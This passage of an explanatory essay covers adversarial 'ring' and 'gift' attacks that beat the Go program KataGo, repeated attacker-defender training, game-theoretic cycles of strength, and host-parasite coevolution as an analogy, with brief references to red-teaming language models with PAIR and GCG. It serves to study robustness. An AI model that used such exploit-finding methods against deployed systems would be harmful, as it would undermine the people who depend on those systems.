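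In February 2024 Wu added positions from both attackers that had beaten the December network. By May, the gift attacker won none of 200 games at 512 visits, and the ring attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained the attacker in the last two rows of the table, which builds an unusually large, oblong ring. That stage of training took 293 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for one day), or about 0.7% of the compute used to train the May 2024 network. The new attacker also beat many older KataGo networks.

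### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's defence was mild, since ring positions made up well under 1% of KataGo's games and his main aim was general strength. Tseng and colleagues therefore built a stronger one. They started with the June 2022 network and the original attacker and ran nine rounds of training. In each round, the defender first played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself, so that it wouldn't lose its skill at ordinary Go. Then the attacker trained against a frozen copy of the new defender.

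D1 to D9 are the defenders, and A1 to A9 are the attackers, each trained to beat the defender with the same number. Tseng and colleagues played all nine attackers against every defender. The table below shows, for three rounds, which side usually wins when the defender has at least a modest amount of search.

| | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | attacker | attacker | attacker |
| D2 | defender | attacker | attacker |
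| D3 | defender | defender | attacker |

Attackers usually beat the defenders they were trained against, and in other pairings the newer side usually won. But attackers A5, A6 and A8 did poorly against the defenders they were trained to beat. Tseng and colleagues suspect that these three got stuck in training, because attacker A9 beat every defender.

Both sides could still beat earlier opponents, so neither was cycling. The defenders' training data included games from all earlier rounds, which kept them practicing against old attackers. The attackers' data from one round had dropped out entirely by the end of the next, but they still beat the old defenders. This matches what Wallace and colleagues found for attackers of language models.

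D9 had beaten every attacker it had trained against, as had each earlier defender. It then lost 59% of its games to A9 at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, although A9 had trained only against defenders using up to 512 visits. Training A9 and all the earlier attackers in the series took 26% of the compute used to train D9, and the last round took less than 4%.

A9 belonged to the same lineage and had trained specifically to beat D9, so this shows only that the series had not run out of successful attacks. Tseng and colleagues also tested an attacker that had no part in the nine rounds. They took the early checkpoint that had produced the gift attack and trained it directly against D9, using less than 5% of the compute used to train D9. It won 81% of games at 512 visits. It too found a ring attack, which left many of its own stones open to capture. D9 could have defeated the attack by capturing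 almost any of them at the right moment.

When D9 searched more, at 4,096 visits, this second attacker won only 4% of games, and further training didn't help. Another attacker, which started from the finished original, won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. Their success at 512 visits wasn't due to searching more than D9 did. When their search was cut from 600 visits to 64, the second attacker still won more than half its games, and the other won as often as before.

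The two attackers that skipped the nine rounds often beat D9 when its search budget was 512 visits, but rarely when it was 4,096. D9 was still vulnerable at 4,096 visits, since A9 won 59% of games there. The other two attackers had failed to find a reliable way to beat it. The attacker that almost never beat Zhang, Xiao and colleagues' finished language model may likewise have missed a weakness in it.

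The nine rounds did produce some transfer. One of the attackers retrained against KataGo's December 2023 network won only 5% of its games against D9, which had never trained against it. The defenders got better at resisting this attacker over the first four rounds, then stopped improving. D9 was therefore harder to beat only for an outside attacker that hadn't prepared for it. In the other direction, A9 won 66% of its games against the December 2023 network at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096.

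D9 lost a little general strength. The June 2022 KataGo won 66% of its games against D9 when both used 4,096 visits, though D9 remained superhuman. The three programs form another cycle, in which the original attacker beats the June 2022 KataGo, which beats D9, which beats the original attacker.

All the attackers in the nine rounds used rings, which differed mainly in their size, place on the board and the stones inside them. A person who knew how to defend against one would almost certainly know how to defend against them all. Wallace and colleagues hope language models will learn this kind of general rule. The Go defenders didn't learn it, even though it is simple enough to explain to a novice.

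### A different kind of network

KataGo and the other vulnerable programs are all known or thought to use convolutional neural networks. Each layer combines information from neighbouring points, so it takes many layers to combine information from distant parts of the board. Wu suspected that KataGo misjudged rings because they can stretch across much of the board.

To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. It learned entirely from self-play, so it couldn't have picked up the weakness from KataGo's games. With enough search it reached the level of top professionals, and it won two of three games against professionals.

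The original attacker, which had never played against the transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After retraining, the attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits. In this case the attacker took more compute to train than the program it beat. The transformer had trained for 563 GPU-days, while the original attacker took 2,223 and its retraining another 409.

Tseng and colleagues also tracked the transformer and, for comparison, a small convolutional program through training. As they trained, both programs became stronger at ordinary Go and more vulnerable to the original attacker. The X column of the invented table in the first section shows the same pattern.

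Other network designs may do better. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, alternated convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 games that Wang and colleagues had supplied, the mixed network reduced the original attack's success from 70.4% to 23.9%. But Ju and colleagues trained their networks for full-size Go on human games instead of self-play, and nobody had adapted the attack to the new network. KataGo itself had resisted the original attack completely and then lost to a retrained version of the attack.

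### Why the weakness persists

Tseng and colleagues think the most likely cause is self-play. KataGo trains only against copies of itself, which share its strength and habits. If one copy wrongly judges a ring to be safe, so does the other, and neither will attack it. The mistake then loses no games, so training doesn't correct it. On this account, self-play removes only the weaknesses that a copy of the program can find, no matter how long it continues.

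Wu gave a more specific explanation in the discussion of the 2023 article. He thinks that KataGo's network counts a group's liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone, adding each stone's own liberties along the way. This works if the group is a line or branches like a tree. In a ring, the total can keep circulating and count the same liberties repeatedly, so a group about to die appears to have plenty. A better method would be harder to learn, and there is little pressure to learn it, because by Wu's estimate large rings in danger occur in fewer than one game in a thousand.

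Wu offered some evidence for this. When he edited a position so that the surrounding stones no longer joined up, KataGo judged it correctly, even though the group inside was still surrounded. Tseng and colleagues found the same with their transformer on a small 11 by 11 board. In a position that was winning for Black, the program estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9%. When they swapped a single stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%.

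The transformer's failure is evidence against blaming convolution, but not against the idea that rings are too rare in training. Rarity also fits the self-play account, since two copies that both misjudge rings seldom end up fighting over one. It may also explain why each defence covered so little. In a later discussion of *Beyond the Board*, the team's own 2024 summary of the Go experiments, Wu pointed out that rings come in an enormous number of tactical varieties. They differ in size, in whether the group inside can survive, and in how many liberties each side has, among other things. An attacker settles on the first variety that works and gains little by looking for others. The next defender then trains on many examples of that variety and almost none of the rest.

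In the same discussion, the writer Gwern suggested that at least some of the newer attacks exploit the search horizon, the limit on how many moves ahead a program can look. If the attacker can delay the capture beyond that limit, the network fails to detect the threat, and the search explores the dangerous line too little to reach the capture. This would explain why more search protects KataGo. The transformer, for example, evaluated the position on the small board correctly once it had 2,048 visits instead of 512.

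But a limited search horizon alone doesn't explain why moving one stone can correct the program's judgement at the same search budget. For ring attacks, both explanations seem to contribute. The network misjudges the ring, and the program can discover the mistake only by searching deep enough to reach the capture. The required depth depends on how early the attacker sets the trap, which would help explain why some ring attacks fail at 4,096 visits while others succeed at 65,536.

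Wu rejected the horizon explanation for the gift attack, where the loss follows within two or three moves. He found that the network's output for these positions stayed the same when he changed the rule on repetition. That rule almost never affects the right move, and similar shapes are usually harmless in real games, so the network had apparently learned to ignore the rule. Because the loss comes so soon, search corrects this mistake more easily, and the attack rarely works much above 1,000 visits.

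### What the defences did achieve

Someone who believes that gains carry over can point out that every defence stopped the attacks it had trained on, and did so with little compute. Over the nine rounds, training the defenders took 282 GPU-days and training the attackers took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues conclude that a Go program might become fully robust if it trained against a large enough collection of attacks. The obstacle is the compute needed to produce them. They suggest faster ways to train attackers, or training with a more varied population of opponents. On this reading, the nine rounds failed because there were too few of them and each had only one attacker.

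New attacks also became harder to train in some respects. Wang and colleagues found that retraining their attacker against the defended KataGo took more computation per point of win rate than the original attack had. They thought that much more of this defensive training could plausibly put KataGo beyond the reach of any attack that is practical to train. At high levels of search, the two attackers that had skipped the nine rounds made almost no progress against D9, while the original attacker had quickly learned to beat the undefended KataGo at those levels.

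The trend isn't consistent, though. The attacker that won 81% of games against D9 at 512 visits was winning over 60% at 256 visits after about 500 GPU-days, fewer than the original attacker needed to learn to exploit the undefended KataGo. Retraining against the May 2024 network took about a quarter as long as retraining against the December 2023 one and produced a stronger attacker, even though the later network had seen more ring positions. Tseng and colleagues attribute this partly to luck, since the earlier attacker had happened to learn a narrow form of the attack that was hard to improve. If luck matters that much, the compute used for one successful attack is a poor guide to how much the next will need. Attackers, like defenders, can also build on earlier versions.

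The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024. KataGo has since moved to larger networks and then to transformers. *Transformers are here*, by the analysis service AI Sensei, reports that the transformers misread complicated fights less often. Tseng and colleagues' own transformer shows that such gains in ordinary strength need not protect against ring attacks. There are signs that the problem remains. *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an interview published by the teaching site Go Magic, lists circular groups among the remaining weaknesses of Go programs. In August 2026 Ke Jie, an eight-time world champion, said that people can now beat the best programs by playing deliberately badly, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). He named neither KataGo nor the ring attack, but said that the method came from research in which very weak programs beat strong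 ones.

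## The view that it depends on the game: cycles of strength and mixed strategies

The results from language models and from Go need not conflict, because the two contests may differ in structure. Researchers who hold the third view use game theory to study that structure. If all strategies in a game can be ranked on a single scale of strength, a program can lose only to a new opponent that is stronger, but if strategies beat one another in a cycle, it can also lose to a weaker one.

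### Splitting a game into strength and circles

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, describe a contest by a function φ(v, w), which gives player v's result against player w. A positive value means that v usually wins. The game is symmetric and zero-sum if, for every pair of players,

φ(v, w) = −φ(w, v).

Subtracting 50% from a win rate puts it in this form. In the invented table from the first section, V4 wins 90% of its games against V1, so φ(V4, V1) is 40 points and φ(V1, V4) is −40.

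Now give each player a rating f(v), equal to its average result against all the players, including the zero it scores against itself. Every result then splits into two parts:

φ(v, w) = [f(v) − f(w)] + c(v, w).

The bracket is the transitive part, the result that the ratings predict. The remainder, c, is the cyclic part. Each player's cyclic results average to zero, so any extra advantage over some opponents comes with an equal disadvantage against others. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every game of this kind splits this way.

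In the invented table, V4 has a rating of 9, V3 6, X 4, V2 −3 and V1 −16. V4's rating is 5 points above X's, so it should win 55% of their games. It actually wins 20%, and the difference of −35 points is the cyclic part of the result.

No other set of ratings would fix this. V4 beats V1, V1 beats X, and X beats V4, so the ratings would have to satisfy f(V4) > f(V1) > f(X) > f(V4), which is impossible. Elo ratings, which are commonly used in chess and Go, have the same limit. They convert the difference between two ratings into a win probability using an S-shaped curve, but the higher-rated player is always the favourite.

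A cyclic part can appear even when no players beat each other in a circle. Suppose A beats B 75% of the time, B beats C 75% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time, as Elo ratings would predict. Subtracting 50% from each win rate leaves 25, 25 and 40 points, and the mismatch between 25 + 25 and 40 is counted as cyclic. Using the logarithm of the odds instead of the win rate removes the mismatch.

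When players beat each other in a cycle, a ranking by average result also depends on who takes part. Klimenko (2015), in *Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World*, proves that the order of at least two players then depends on which group they are compared against. If a second copy of X joins the invented table, V4 drops from first place to third, behind V3 and X, although no program has changed.

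In a purely transitive game, the choice of training opponent hardly matters, because whatever improves the learner against one opponent improves it against all. In practice, though, a learner gains little from an opponent it almost always beats, because its actions barely affect its reward. Self-play solves that problem by supplying opponents of similar strength. In a transitive game, each version that beats its predecessor also beats all earlier versions. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that self-play relies on local improvement leading to global improvement, and that this fails in games with cycles.

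### Rock-paper-scissors and fictitious play

In rock-paper-scissors, every move has a rating of zero, so the game is entirely cyclic. A program that starts with rock and trains only against its latest version will learn paper, then scissors, then rock again. Its fourth version is identical to its first, even though each version beats the one before it in every game.

In fictitious play, each player chooses the best response to the average of all the opponent's past moves. If both players start with the same move and follow the same rule, they always make the same choice, so one sequence of moves describes them both. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) calls this symmetric learning and links it to self-play.

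Suppose the program starts with rock and keeps its current move whenever another is equally good. It plays rock once, paper three times, scissors six times, rock nine times, and so on, with each later run three rounds longer than the one before. The table shows the average at the end of four of the rock runs. Exploitability is measured as in the first section, where a player who always chooses rock scores 1.

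| Rounds played | Rock (%) | Paper (%) | Scissors (%) | Length of latest run | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 19 | 53 | 16 | 32 | 9 | 0.21 |
| 136 | 40 | 26 | 33 | 27 | 0.07 |
| 1,396 | 36 | 31 | 33 | 90 | 0.02 |

The average approaches one third for each move, but the latest version never improves. After 1,396 rounds it has played rock 90 times in a row, and an opponent who plays paper beats it every time.

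George Brown proposed fictitious play in 1951. That same year, Julia Robinson proved that the exploitability of the two players' average strategies under fictitious play shrinks to zero in every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of strategies. The theorem covers only the averages, so a developer who deploys only the final checkpoint gets no guarantee. To benefit from the theorem, the developer would have to deploy a random mixture of all the saved versions, or a program trained to imitate that mixture.

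The theorem also requires each best response to be the best of all the game's strategies. Lanctot and colleagues note that fictitious play can work with approximate best responses. But if the search never includes some strategy, the average may converge to a mixture which that strategy beats.

### Two more moves

Adding two moves to rock-paper-scissors shows how badly this can go. The first, O, beats rock, paper and scissors. The second, W, loses to those three but beats O. Each row below gives one move's results, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

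| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | O | W | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| O | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.4 |
| W | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −0.4 |

A lineage that never produces O or W will settle on an even mixture of rock, paper and scissors. No strategy in the lineage can beat that mixture, so tests within the lineage will show no weakness. But the mixture loses every game to O, so it is as exploitable as a player who always chooses rock.

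We can find the equilibrium of the full game by treating the even mixture of rock, paper and scissors as a single move, M. O beats M, M beats W, and W beats O, so these three form another game of rock-paper-scissors, and each has probability one third. M's third is split evenly among rock, paper and scissors, so each of those has probability one ninth.

O loses every game to W, although the ratings predict an easy win for O because it has the highest average of the five moves and W has the lowest. KataGo similarly loses to an attacker that amateurs can beat. A developer who discarded the weakest versions would discard W, and O would then seem unbeatable.

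A developer also could not have recognised W's value before O appeared, because W loses to all three other moves. Balduzzi and colleagues point out more generally that a strategy that seems worse than all the others may belong to a cycle that nobody has fully observed.

### Choosing the mixture of opponents

Fictitious play gives every past version equal weight, including the earliest and weakest. Lanctot and colleagues proposed a more general procedure, policy-space response oracles, that leaves the weights open. A policy is a complete way of playing, such as a trained network, and an oracle is a method for finding a best response. The procedure runs as follows:

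1. Start with one policy for each player, usually random play.
2. Play the policies against one another and record the average results in a table.
3. Use the table to choose a mixture of opponents.
4. Train a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn from that mixture.
5. Add the new policy to the set and return to step 2.

If the mixture contains only the newest policy, the model trains against its latest version. If the mixture weights all the policies equally, the procedure is fictitious play. If the mixture is the equilibrium of the table, the procedure is the double oracle algorithm, an older method that finds an equilibrium of the whole game if every best response is exact.

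The self-play survey by Zhang and colleagues works through this last method for rock-paper-scissors. The method starts with rock, then adds paper, scissors, and the even mixture of the three. In the five-move game, the best response to that mixture is O. O beats every other move in the set, so the next best response is W, which completes the set. If reinforcement learning fails to find O at step 4, the procedure stops at three moves, and nothing in the table looks wrong.

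Lanctot and colleagues tested a faster, parallel version of the procedure in laser tag, where players from separate training runs had earned much less together than players from the same run. Training against mixtures cut this drop in earnings from 34% to 5.5% on the small map and from 72% to 15% on the largest. The new partners had trained by the same method, so they were outsiders only in a limited sense.

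The team also tested their procedure in Leduc poker, a simplified game with six cards. Policies trained with it won more from a fixed set of opponents than policies trained with a neural-network version of fictitious play. By the end of training, however, the fictitious-play policies were less exploitable, meaning that they would lose less to the strongest possible opponent.

Balduzzi and colleagues compared training methods on two games in which many strategies beat one another in circles. In one of them, Colonel Blotto, each player divides ten coins among three areas and wins each area where they have placed more coins than their opponent. The final program from self-play did worse than sets of programs trained against mixtures. When the team kept all the versions from the self-play run, the collection slightly outperformed two of the three rival methods in Blotto. It still came last in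 the other game, though by a smaller margin. Together, the past versions had useful strategies that the final one lacked.

### The spinning-top hypothesis

Few real games are as cyclic as rock-paper-scissors. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, suggest that the games people like to play share the shape of a spinning top, where height represents strength and width represents the amount of cycling among strategies of similar strength. The bottom is narrow because few strategies lose to everything. The middle is wide because average players have many styles, each good against some and bad against others. The shape narrows again towards the upper tip, where skill matters more and style matters less.

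If the hypothesis is right, the same training can succeed or fail depending on how strong the program already is. A program in the wide middle needs opponents with many different styles, while one that starts near the tip, perhaps because it first learned from human experts or can search ahead, needs fewer.

Czarnecki and colleagues prove that the middle can be very wide. In their construction, each player uses its early moves to signal an identity number while either side can still win. Once both know who they are facing, they play out the result that a prearranged table gives for that pair. With n bits of signalling, any pattern of wins and losses among about 2ⁿ strategies is possible. Tic-tac-toe allows 47 such strategies. In Go, players can signal by the order in which they fill their own half of the board, which allows a circle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. These strategies lose on purpose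 to certain opponents, so a program trained to win would be unlikely to adopt them, and the proof does not show that strong players run into such circles.

The team measures width with Nash clustering. They compute an equilibrium over all the strategies, and the strategies with positive weight in it form the first cluster. They remove these, compute an equilibrium over the rest to get the second cluster, and continue until none are left. A game that follows ratings exactly has one strategy in each cluster. Rock-paper-scissors has a single cluster of three, and the five-move game has a single cluster of five.

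In the invented table from the first section, the equilibrium gives 60% of the weight to X and 20% each to V2 and V3, so these three form the first cluster. V4 forms the second and V1 the third. V4 has the highest average and beats V2 and V3, but it loses so heavily to X that it wins only 39% of its games against the equilibrium mixture. A higher cluster is therefore better as a whole, although some of its members may lose to strategies in lower clusters.

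### How large the opponent pool must be

Czarnecki and colleagues first consider an idealised game with strict layers, in which every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. The learner keeps a pool of fixed size, and each new version must beat every member of the pool before replacing one of them. The learner will reach the top if the pool is at least as large as the widest layer it still has to pass through. This is because a new version can't come from a layer below the pool's strongest member. It can come from the same layer for a while, but once the pool covers that layer, only a strategy from a higher layer can beat every member.

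The corresponding result for Nash clusters is that if the pool contains an entire cluster, any strategy that beats every member belongs to a higher cluster. It is hard to know when a cluster is complete. In the five-move game, the cluster containing rock, paper and scissors also includes O and W, so a pool of only the first three is incomplete even though it seems to cover every style. O beats all three without belonging to a higher cluster. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that finding the width of the widest layer would require searching the entire game tree, which would be enough to solve the game.

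KataGo's defeat fits the strict version poorly. KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo. Cycles can't cross layers, so all three would have to share one layer. That would mean either that Go still has large cycles far above amateur level, or that KataGo is much further from perfect play than its results against people suggest.

The team tested the hypothesis on small games such as Connect Four, tic-tac-toe, and 3×3 and 4×4 Go. They created about 1,000 players per game from standard search algorithms, varying how far each looked ahead and including some that tried to lose. The clusters were largest among players of middling strength. The team then simulated training, starting with a pool of the weakest players and repeatedly replacing the oldest player with one that beat the pool on average. Training with small pools cycled. Above a critical pool size,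 which varied by game, training reached the strongest player in almost every case.

Some theoretical games behaved differently. A pool of one was enough when results followed Elo ratings exactly, but no pool size prevented cycling in a purely cyclic game. In Colonel Blotto, the clusters kept growing as players got stronger, because a good player has to mix over more and more equivalent ways of arranging the coins.

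The simulations' main limitation for the question of transfer is that each new version came from the same fixed list of players. They show whether training can reach the best player on that list, but they include no opponents from outside it. Czarnecki and colleagues also found a spinning-top shape among 900 StarCraft agents from AlphaStar's league, but they caution that the shape partly reflects how those agents trained.

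### Circles in chess and xiangqi

Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) looked for the same shape in human play in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, using more than a billion games from two online chess sites. They grouped players into narrow rating bands and treated each band as a strategy. For each pair of bands, they calculated the average score against each other, with each side playing both colours. Cycling was greatest at ratings between 1300 and 1700, where most players are. In simulated training, pools of 50 or more strategies reached the highest ratings.

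The measurements support the hypothesis only weakly. A rating band combines many players with different styles, so cycles between individual styles may disappear in the average. Chance can also create cycles between evenly matched bands. When Czarnecki and colleagues added random noise to a game that followed Elo ratings, its clusters grew considerably. Where two bands had no games against each other, Sanjaya and colleagues filled in the result that Elo ratings predict. Such gaps are most likely at very high and very low ratings, and the filled-in results can't form cycles among themselves, so the method may account for part of the narrowing at both ends. The figure of 50 refers to rating bands, and doesn't show how many checkpoints a developer should keep.

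Li, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *JiangJun*, found a similar shape in over 10,000 human games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess, using nearly the same method. Their more relevant finding is a cycle among three successive checkpoints of a program trained by self-play. The first beat the second in 62% of games, the second beat the third in 54%, and the third beat the first in 63%. (The paper misprints the last pairing, but only this reading forms the cycle it describes.) They report at least 100 games per pairing. With only 100, the 54% score could easily be chance, and the cycle depends on that result.

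Li and colleagues then trained a new program, JiangJun, with policy-space response oracles. Its training draws opponents according to their weights in the current pool's equilibrium and discards the member with the least weight. This is safer than discarding the member with the lowest average, because it would keep W once O was in the pool. But before O was added, W would have had no weight and could have been discarded.

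JiangJun beat the team's standard self-play program in more than 85% of games. The team also trained an attacker against each program. The attackers won 25.53% of games against the standard program and 8.41% against JiangJun. The mixture of opponents may have made JiangJun less exploitable, but JiangJun was also much stronger overall, which usually makes a program harder to beat. Both attackers learned by the standard self-play algorithm, so a method designed to find unusual weaknesses might have done better.

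### More than two players, and unequal roles

In a two-player, symmetric, zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy at least breaks even on average against every opponent, whether or not the opponent comes from the same lineage. With three players this guarantee disappears. Suppose three players each choose heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two loses one point to each of them. If all three always choose heads, nobody can gain by changing, so this is an equilibrium, and so is all three always choosing tails. A program that learned heads in self-play will never lose to its own past versions, but it will lose every game against two outsiders who learned tails. No strategy is safe, since even a player who chooses at random loses an average of one point per game to two opponents who always match each other.

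Lanctot and colleagues warn that, with more than two players, training against one equilibrium can overfit to it. Their tests included a three-player version of Leduc poker, where they added up how much each player could gain by changing strategy alone. Even a total of zero would not have shown that the policies were safe against two new opponents at once. Equilibria in such games are hard to compute. Zhang and colleagues describe methods that use other solutions, such as correlated equilibrium, in which players coordinate through a shared signal. Team games like Dota 2 avoid the problem if each team counts as a single player.

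Attacks on language models usually involve two sides with different jobs, so two defenders cannot play each other. Balduzzi and colleagues leave out such contests, along with those between predators and prey or hosts and parasites, because they are much harder to analyse. Each competitor could instead play both roles, as Czarnecki and colleagues arrange for games with turns, but that would rate an attacker and a defender only as a pair.

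Something like a cycle of strength can still occur in these contests, because the ranking of defenders can depend on the attacker. In the tests by Paulus and colleagues described earlier, the AdvGame version of the Qwen model was far more robust to PAIR than the Self-RedTeam version, but no more robust to GCG. This is not a true reversal, but nobody could have predicted both results from a single robustness score.

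## Whether adaptation accumulates or cycles: evidence from hosts and parasites

Game theory can show that a contest allows cycles, but finding out whether two sides that adapt to each other follow one takes observation. Biologists have observed such adaptation in hosts and parasites, whose roles are as unequal as those of a language model and its attackers. Much of the evidence comes from bacteria and phages, the viruses that infect them. A phage attaches to a molecule on the bacterium's surface (a receptor), injects its DNA and multiplies until the cell bursts. Bacteria can evolve resistance through changes to the receptor, and phages can evolve in response through changes to the tail fibres that attach to it. Biologists call this mutual adaptation coevolution.

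### The time-shift test

Many bacteria and phages survive freezing, so a frozen sample can serve as a checkpoint. It stops evolving, but researchers can thaw it later and test it against any opponent. A typical experiment runs as follows:

1. Researchers put bacteria and phages in a flask together. Every day or two they move a small part of the mixture to fresh medium, so that both sides keep multiplying and adapting.
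2. They freeze a sample at regular intervals.
3. At the end they thaw the samples and separate the phages from the bacteria.
4. They expose bacteria from one date to phages from earlier dates, the same date and later dates.
5. They record how often the phages infect the bacteria, which shows up as a clear patch in a layer of bacterial growth.

The results fill a grid like the attacker-defender grids in earlier sections, with phages as the attackers. Pairs from the same date lie on the diagonal. Past phages are like attackers that a defender's lineage has already faced, and future phages are like those of the next rounds.

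The diagonal alone is little evidence of whether the two sides are improving or cycling, because the infection rate between contemporaries can stay level in both cases if a counter-adaptation soon follows every new defence. Koskella and Parr (2015), in *The evolution of bacterial resistance against bacteriophages in the horse chestnut phyllosphere*, explain how the rest of the grid separates the two cases. Under escalation, bacteria resist phages from every earlier date. Under fluctuating selection, they resist phages from the recent past but are vulnerable again to older ones, because they have lost the defences that worked against those. A test that goes back only one step can't distinguish the two, since bacteria resist recent phages in both cases.

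By this standard, the nine rounds of Go training count as escalation, yet attackers that had not taken part in them could still beat the final defender. A time-shift test shows whether gains accumulate within a lineage, but biologists also need opponents from outside it to find out whether those gains transfer.

### How infection depends on genes

In the gene-for-gene model, each resistance gene in the host blocks every parasite that lacks the matching counter-gene. Hosts can accumulate resistance genes, and parasites counter-genes, one at a time. The table shows which parasites can infect which hosts.

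| | Host with no resistance genes | Host with gene 1 | Host with genes 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parasite with no counter-genes | infects | – | – |
| Parasite with counter-gene 1 | infects | infects | – |
| Parasite with counter-genes 1 and 2 | infects | infects | infects |

The parasites' host ranges are nested, meaning a parasite with a broader range can infect every host that one with a narrower range can. A parasite that gains a counter-gene can still infect its old hosts, so its range can keep widening. It can also infect foreign hosts that rely on the same resistance genes, but not those with a resistance gene it has no counter-gene for.

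In the matching-allele model, a parasite can infect only the type of host that it matches.

| | Host A | Host B | Host C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parasite A | infects | – | – |
| Parasite B | – | infects | – |
| Parasite C | – | – | infects |

The parasites here all have equally narrow host ranges, and one that adapts to a new host can no longer infect the old one. When host A is the most common, the parasite that matches it spreads. That reduces the number of A hosts, so hosts B and C become more common, and the parasites that match them spread in turn. Each type of host has an advantage while it is rare, so the types can keep rising and falling without any lasting gain. Engelstädter (2015) found that cycling in such models also depends heavily on whether the organisms reproduce sexually and how often their genes recombine.

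Gene-for-gene contests can fluctuate too, because a broad range usually comes at a price. Without one, as Poullain, Gandon and colleagues (2007), in *The evolution of specificity in evolving and coevolving antagonistic interactions*, point out, a parasite that infects every host would evolve. Suppose that a counter-gene slows a parasite's growth by a fraction c, and that a share p of hosts carry the resistance gene it defeats. A parasite with the counter-gene infects all hosts and grows at a rate proportional to 1 − c. A parasite without it grows at full speed but infects only 1 − p of the hosts. The counter-gene spreads only while

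1 − c > 1 − p, or p > c.

A parasite gene that overcomes host resistance but lowers the parasite's fitness by 10% is beneficial only while more than 10% of hosts are resistant. If resistance becomes rarer than that, selection removes the gene, and the parasite's descendants have to acquire it again when resistance returns.

Researchers try to tell the models apart by testing many parasite types on many host types and checking which of the two patterns appears. Gurney and colleagues (2017) note that the particular combination of host and parasite often mattered in these experiments, but the results were generally inconclusive about which pattern it followed.

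### Escalation slows down

In 2002, Angus Buckling and Paul Rainey set up what became a standard experiment, using the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and a phage that infects it. Time-shift tests showed escalation. Phages from two transfers earlier infected fewer of the bacteria than contemporary phages did, and phages from two transfers later infected more.

*Host-parasite coevolutionary arms races give way to fluctuating selection* (2011) followed the same pair in longer experiments, combining infection tests with the sequence of the phage's tail-fibre gene. Escalation, which is typical of short experiments, slowed over time, while fluctuating selection continued throughout and became increasingly important. The paper's explanation matches the calculation above: the broader a phage's range or a bacterium's resistance became, the more it reduced fitness. The paper suggests that escalation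 may often give way to fluctuating selection, since biologists have found similar reductions in fitness in many other species.

The environment also matters. In *Higher resources decrease fluctuating selection during host–parasite coevolution*, Lopez Pascua, Hall and colleagues found that giving coevolving bacteria and phages more nutrients moved them away from fluctuating selection. So adaptation between the same two opponents can accumulate or cycle, depending on how long they have been coevolving and the nutrients available.

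### Bacteria that keep a record of past attackers

About half of all bacteria have an immune system called CRISPR-Cas, which works somewhat like an archive of past opponents. It copies short pieces of phage DNA, known as spacers, into the bacterium's genome and later uses them to recognise and cut matching DNA. A phage can escape by mutating the piece that a spacer matches. The bacterium can then add another spacer, and a phage has to escape all of them.

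Common, Morley and colleagues (2019), in *CRISPR-Cas immunity leads to a coevolutionary arms race*, kept 48 populations of the bacterium *Streptococcus thermophilus* with a phage for up to 30 days. They studied in detail eight populations where the phage had lasted at least nine days. They took 12 bacteria and 12 phages from each population on days 1, 4 and 9, and tested all 36 of its bacteria against all 36 of its phages.

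| | Day 1 | Day 4 | Day 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of phages that the average bacterium resisted (%) | 1 | 67 | 99 |
| Share of bacteria that the average phage infected (%) | 29 | 57 | 53 |

The bacteria's resistance kept accumulating, but the phages stopped improving after day 4. In 44 of the 48 populations, the phage was extinct by day 16, though at the highest starting dose it had usually killed all the bacteria first. Escalation can therefore end because one side can't adapt fast enough.

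These tests paired bacteria only with phages from their own flask, so they don't show how the bacteria would do against a different phage. But before the experiment began, the strain's two active CRISPR systems already held an archive of 44 spacers. None of them fully matched the experimental phage, and the bacteria had almost no resistance on day 1. Such an archive can give nearly complete protection against one lineage of attackers but none against an attacker whose DNA the bacteria have never sampled.

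### Parasites revived from a pond

The mud in some ponds preserves a record of wild animals' ancestors, roughly like samples frozen at regular intervals. Dormant eggs of the water flea *Daphnia magna* sink into it, as do spores of *Pasteuria ramosa*, a bacterium that infects and sterilises the flea. For *Host–parasite 'Red Queen' dynamics archived in pond sediment* (2007), Decaestecker, Gaba and colleagues took two cores of mud from a Belgian pond and cut them into layers two centimetres thick, each covering two to four years. The oldest layer was at most about 39 years old. They hatched the eggs, revived the parasites, and exposed water fleas from each layer to parasites from the same layer, the older layer below and the younger layer above.

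Contemporary parasites infected 65% of the water fleas on average, parasites from the past 55%, and parasites from the future 57%. The contemporary parasites did better than those from the past in 10 of 13 comparisons and better than those from the future in 11. The parasites seem to have adapted to the hosts of their own time and lost that advantage a few years later. If they had been escalating, the future parasites should have done best.

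The effect was only borderline significant overall (p = 0.05). It was clearer in the core where the team had revived three parasite samples per layer, and absent in the core with only one per layer. Parasite samples varied a lot, so a single sample may not represent its period well.

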